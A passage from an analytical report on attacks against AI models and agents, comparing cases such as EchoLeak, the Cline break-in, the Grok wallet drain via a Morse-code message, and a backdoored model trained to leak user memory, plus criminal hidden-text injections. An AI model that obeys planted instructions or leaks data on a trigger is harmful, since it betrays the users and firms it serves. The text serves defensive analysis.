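| Supabase ticket | Agent | Data | Yes | Laboratory demonstration | A read-only database account |
| Copilot's confidential-email fault | Data | Agent | No | Fault in a product, no attacker | A separate check for labelled mail |
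| Drift | Client | Data | No | Real intrusion | Tokens that work only from Drift's servers |
| Klue | Client | Data | No | Real intrusion | Deleting an unused GitHub token |
| Nx | Client | Agent, data | No, the malware gave it orders directly | Real intrusion | Waiting a day before installing new versions |
| Cline | Agent | Client | Probably | Real intrusion | Denying the agent the ability to run commands |
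| Binance | Client | Possibly agent | Not disclosed | Real intrusion | Running the coding test in a disposable virtual machine |
| Hugging Face | Base model | Data | No | Real intrusion, by models under test | Opening datasets on an isolated machine without credentials |
| Back-Reveal | Base model | Agent, data | No, it was trained to leak | Laboratory demonstration | A short list of approved sites |

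EchoLeak and the Supabase ticket are the two cases where someone certainly deceived a model, and researchers carried out both. Most of the real intrusions relied on stolen credentials or malicious files. Even at Binance, where an AI tool played some part, Constantin reports that the attackers spent five months getting into employees' computers before they used the tool.

These cases can't show that prompt injection is rare, because an attack that tricks an assistant may leave almost no trace, whereas queries made with a stolen token appear in a log.

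All the controls in the last column work outside the model, and most are older than language models. But they are easy to pick in hindsight. Each would have blocked the specific attack used, but the attacker might then have found another route, as Cato's researchers did after Microsoft fixed EchoLeak.

### Five conditions for a leak

Matsuoka's five conditions for theft by a backdoored model also help in comparing other thefts. He writes them as a formula:

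S ∧ T ∧ A ∧ E ∧ R

Here ∧ means "and", and the letters stand for secret, trigger, authority, egress (a way out) and recipient.

| Condition | EchoLeak | Drift | Back-Reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | Mail and files the employee could open | Customers' Salesforce records | What the agent's memory held about the user |
| Trigger | A question that made Copilot retrieve the email | None | Ordinary words from the user's field |
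| Authority | Copilot could search and put an image in its answer | The token's scopes | The agent could call its tools |
| Way out | An image request relayed by Teams | Salesforce's normal export | A request that looked like a search |
| Recipient | The attacker's server | The intruder | The attacker's server |

EchoLeak fits this pattern well. Microsoft's fix removed one condition, the route for sending data out, but left the other four in place, so the ReLeak attacks needed only new routes.

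The backdoored model fits Matsuoka's conditions best, since Matsuoka wrote them for it. The lethal trifecta can miss this case because it requires the agent to read untrusted content. Back-Reveal's trigger could come from the user's own question, so an agent could leak data without reading any untrusted content. Matsuoka's broader term "trigger" covers both untrusted content and the user's question.

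The Drift case fits the five conditions poorly. The intruder could use the tokens at any time, so there was no meaningful trigger. A single token also provided the secret, the authority and the way out, so cancelling it removed all three. Drift's customers therefore had fewer than the five places to stop a theft that the conditions suggest.

The formula also gives only a yes-or-no result. A limit on how many records an account may fetch in an hour leaves every condition true, yet it could have greatly reduced what the Klue thieves took. The confidential-email fault doesn't count as a leak under the formula because no outsider received anything, even though a safeguard that customers relied on had failed.

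Some of the conditions are much easier to remove than others. In a related analysis of attacks that destroy data, Matsuoka notes that ruling out a trigger requires judging the meaning or origin of text, and that these judgements may be incomplete. Software outside the model, by contrast, can reliably enforce limits on authority. A list of permissions that the model interprets is not reliable enforcement, which is consistent with the tests in which models broke access rules written into their prompts.

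### Why proof of each step is not proof of the whole attack

Matsuoka grades evidence about attacks on four levels. Level A is a controlled experiment, such as Back-Reveal. Level B is troubling behaviour in a real product or released model, without proof of malice. EchoLeak seems to belong there. Level C is a confirmed incident, such as the Drift breach. Level D is a claim with no reproducible observation. News coverage doesn't raise an event's level, so twenty articles on ReLeak are still evidence of one set of researchers' attacks.

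He applies these grades to each step of an attack separately, and his main rule is that a grade given to every step does not automatically apply to the whole attack. If every step has happened somewhere, the whole attack is feasible, but nobody has shown that it took place. The whole attack reaches Level C only when a single real case includes all the defining steps and investigators can tell which part of the system caused what.

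The Cline break-in shows why this matters. Khan demonstrated the injection on a copy of Cline's project, not on the original, according to his statement in the AI Incident Database. Cline confirms that the flaw exposed its publishing token and that a stranger later used the token. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) concludes that the stranger exploited the flaw Khan had published. This is the most likely explanation, but Cline's account does not explain how the stranger obtained the token. By Matsuoka's rule, the unauthorised release is a confirmed incident, while the full path from injection to release remains an inference.

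Success rates from one experiment do not carry over to another. Multiplying the rates for separate steps can give a misleading figure for the whole attack, just as multiplying the failure rates of a classifier and a model can when their failures aren't independent.

The rule is strict, but a company shouldn't wait for Level C evidence before adding defences, because that evidence usually requires a victim. Matsuoka recommends defences against the large compound attack he describes, although he found no record of one.

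### Criminal use of indirect injection in 2026

There is plenty of evidence that people are attempting prompt injection. In March, Unit 42, the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team, published *Fooling AI Agents*, a report on injections found on the web. One scam page contained hidden text meant to persuade an AI ad reviewer to approve the page. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text pushing agents to make cryptocurrency payments. In October, Barracuda, which sells email security, found phishing emails written to manipulate both the human reader and an AI assistant, according to *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026).

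Criminals have also begun to sell prompt injection tools. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes subscriptions, starting at about $150 a month, for software that hides instructions in emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages. Proofpoint calls the methods experimental and doubts that agents would process the hidden text in one of the PDF files as intended. It also suggests that criminals have been slow to adopt injection because deceiving people still works very well.

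Google's search of archived web pages supports this picture of crude experiments. Some pages contained instructions for agents to delete every file on the user's computer, but Google thought these were unlikely to succeed. The search began with well-known phrases, so it may have missed unusual wording, and it left out most social media.

One attack that did cause a loss took place in May 2026, when someone used a message in Morse code on X to get Grok, xAI's chatbot, and Bankrbot, an agent that handles cryptocurrency, to transfer 3 billion tokens from a wallet linked to Grok. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, values the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* adds that the attacker first gave the wallet a digital collectible that enabled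 it to make transfers. Grok's account on X controlled the wallet, so anyone who could get Grok to post the right reply could spend the money. Bankr, the company behind the agent, says it has recovered about 80 per cent.

In the Grok case, deceiving the model led to a confirmed loss of money, but the attacker took no private data. At Cline, an injection probably led to a compromise, but no private data is known to have been lost. None of these reports names a company that lost confidential records through an indirect injection. Attempts are increasing and the tools are for sale, but very few successful thefts have been publicly documented.

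### The case for a separate field

People who want a separate field argue that language models have no boundary between instructions and data. Security teams can normally fix a flaw and move on, but with a language model they have to manage a risk that remains after every fix. This requires different working habits and different promises to customers.

Testing changes too, because a model may refuse an instruction on one run and follow it on the next. Suppose a developer wants to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that an attack succeeds less than once in 1,000 attempts. If the attempts are independent, the number of tests n that must all pass satisfies

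0.999^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≈ 3,000

If one of those tests failed, the developer would need to run more. Even 3,000 successes would be weak evidence of how the model would handle an attack the developer had not thought of, or of how the next version would behave.

The third argument concerns authority. A deceived assistant passes ordinary permission checks, so the test has to be whether Ines wanted the action, and she expresses her wishes only in ordinary language. After its break-in, Cline concluded that letting a model run commands while it reads strangers' text amounts to letting every GitHub user run them. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang add "agency control" to the traditional security goals of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Under this goal, a model must not exceed what its user intended or what company policy allows. No existing table of permissions fully records the user's intent or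 the company's policy.

### The case for treating it as ordinary security

The opposing view is that a language model is a new component in systems with old security problems. Snyk describes the Cline attack as a chain of weaknesses that specialists already understood, and Cline agrees that only the combination was new. The confused deputy problem and information-flow control are decades old. The remedies in the table are mostly access control, careful handling of software suppliers, and sound web programming.

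The supposedly special features of language models have older parallels. Employees take instructions in ordinary language, react differently on different days and sometimes trust a stranger, as the Binance engineer did with a fake recruiter. Firms deal with this by limiting what one person can do alone. Race conditions, like the one in SearchLeak, also make ordinary programs behave differently from run to run.

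In practice, a firm that hands "AI security" to a separate team may buy prompt filters while nobody checks which suppliers hold its access tokens.

The comparison with employees is imperfect because an attacker can practise on the same model that Ines's assistant uses, as often as a subscription allows, but has no copy of Ines to practise on. An email that works may also work at thousands of other firms on the same day. A company can retrain or reassign a gullible employee, but it can seldom retrain a model it rents.

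Hashemi Natanzi and Tang sensibly count an ordinary flaw as a language-model vulnerability only if the model changes the attack's path or impact. SQL injection alone doesn't qualify, but it does if a model writes the query or if untrusted text from the database enters a prompt. By this test, the Supabase ticket qualifies but Drift does not. Nx is borderline because the malware used AI tools for a search it could partly have done without them.

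The cases suggest that this work is a specialism within security rather than a separate field. Measuring how often a model follows planted instructions, finding backdoors and tracking the origin of each piece of text in a prompt all require knowledge that few web developers have. But the people who already manage accounts, databases and suppliers control most of the measures that limit the damage, and a specialist could fix very little without their cooperation.

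### The National Cyber Security Centre's position

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre took a similar position in December 2025. He treats the flaw as new, but his most important advice is traditional. He recommends using ordinary software to limit what the system can do, instead of relying on keeping hostile text away from the model. He also warns buyers to beware of any product that claims to stop prompt injection, and says a company that can't tolerate the remaining risk may have to do that job without a language model.

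He also passes on a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. While Ines's assistant read the haulier's message, it could then look up only what the haulier was entitled to see, which would keep the price list safe. But the rule would also make the assistant less useful to her. After reading the dairy's complaint, it could quote the dairy's own terms but couldn't consult an internal note on how large a refund the firm would accept.

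He argues that monitoring matters because attackers usually need several attempts. Defenders may notice failed tool calls while an attacker is still refining the attack, at least if the attacker is practising on the victim's own system.

He bases his warning on the history of SQL injection. Attacks peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them, and it took a decade of breaches to produce safer defaults. He fears a similar wave as companies build language models into most of their software. The comparison may be too hopeful, because web developers eventually had a complete fix to adopt, and developers using language models may not.

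### Other ways to divide the subject

The four layers sort failures by where they happen. Other schemes ask different questions, and each leaves something out.

OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, publishes a list of the ten main risks in applications built on language models, with prompt injection first. The 2025 edition also includes disclosure of sensitive information, careless handling of a model's output, and excessive agency, which means giving a model more power than its job needs. Developers can use the list as a checklist, but it mixes causes with consequences. EchoLeak falls under at least three entries, and the list does not show the order in which those problems occurred.

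OWASP's definition of prompt injection, which Proofpoint quotes, is also broader than the one based on an attacker's instructions, because it includes accidents. If a supplier's manual tells the reader to delete the old settings file, and Ines's assistant does so while summarising the manual, OWASP would count that as an indirect injection even though there was no attacker.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) classifies attacks on machine learning by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. This taxonomy gives researchers a common vocabulary, and Matsuoka follows it where he can. But a taxonomy of attacks has no natural place for failures without an attacker, such as the confidential-email fault or a restructuring plan that too many employees can open.

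Hashemi Natanzi and Tang find the term "poisoning" too vague unless the stage is specified, because tampering with training data and planting a document in a company's files require different defences. Their eight stages separate the two attacks. The stages also include maintenance, which covers monitoring, updates and restoring an earlier version, none of which fits neatly into the four layers. However, they omit the user's own computer.

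Matsuoka lists six places where hidden behaviour can enter an agent system, from the weights to an incoming email. One is the harness, with its startup instructions and extensions. The four layers include no separate place for the harness, which is a defect. Calling SearchLeak an agent-layer failure, for example, would wrongly suggest that a better model could have prevented it. But Matsuoka's list concerns planted behaviour, so it barely covers files that a company has shared too widely.

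The client layer is also too broad. It groups Ines's laptop with the servers of a supplier like Drift, although her firm can replace the laptop but can't inspect the servers. The base-model layer similarly covers both tampering during training and a break-in at the company that hosts the finished model.

The four layers are most useful for assigning repairs at a firm like Ines's, where different people look after the assistant, the database, the laptops and the choice of model. They are less useful for a product like Microsoft 365 Copilot, because Microsoft runs almost all of it and one attack can depend on several of its services.
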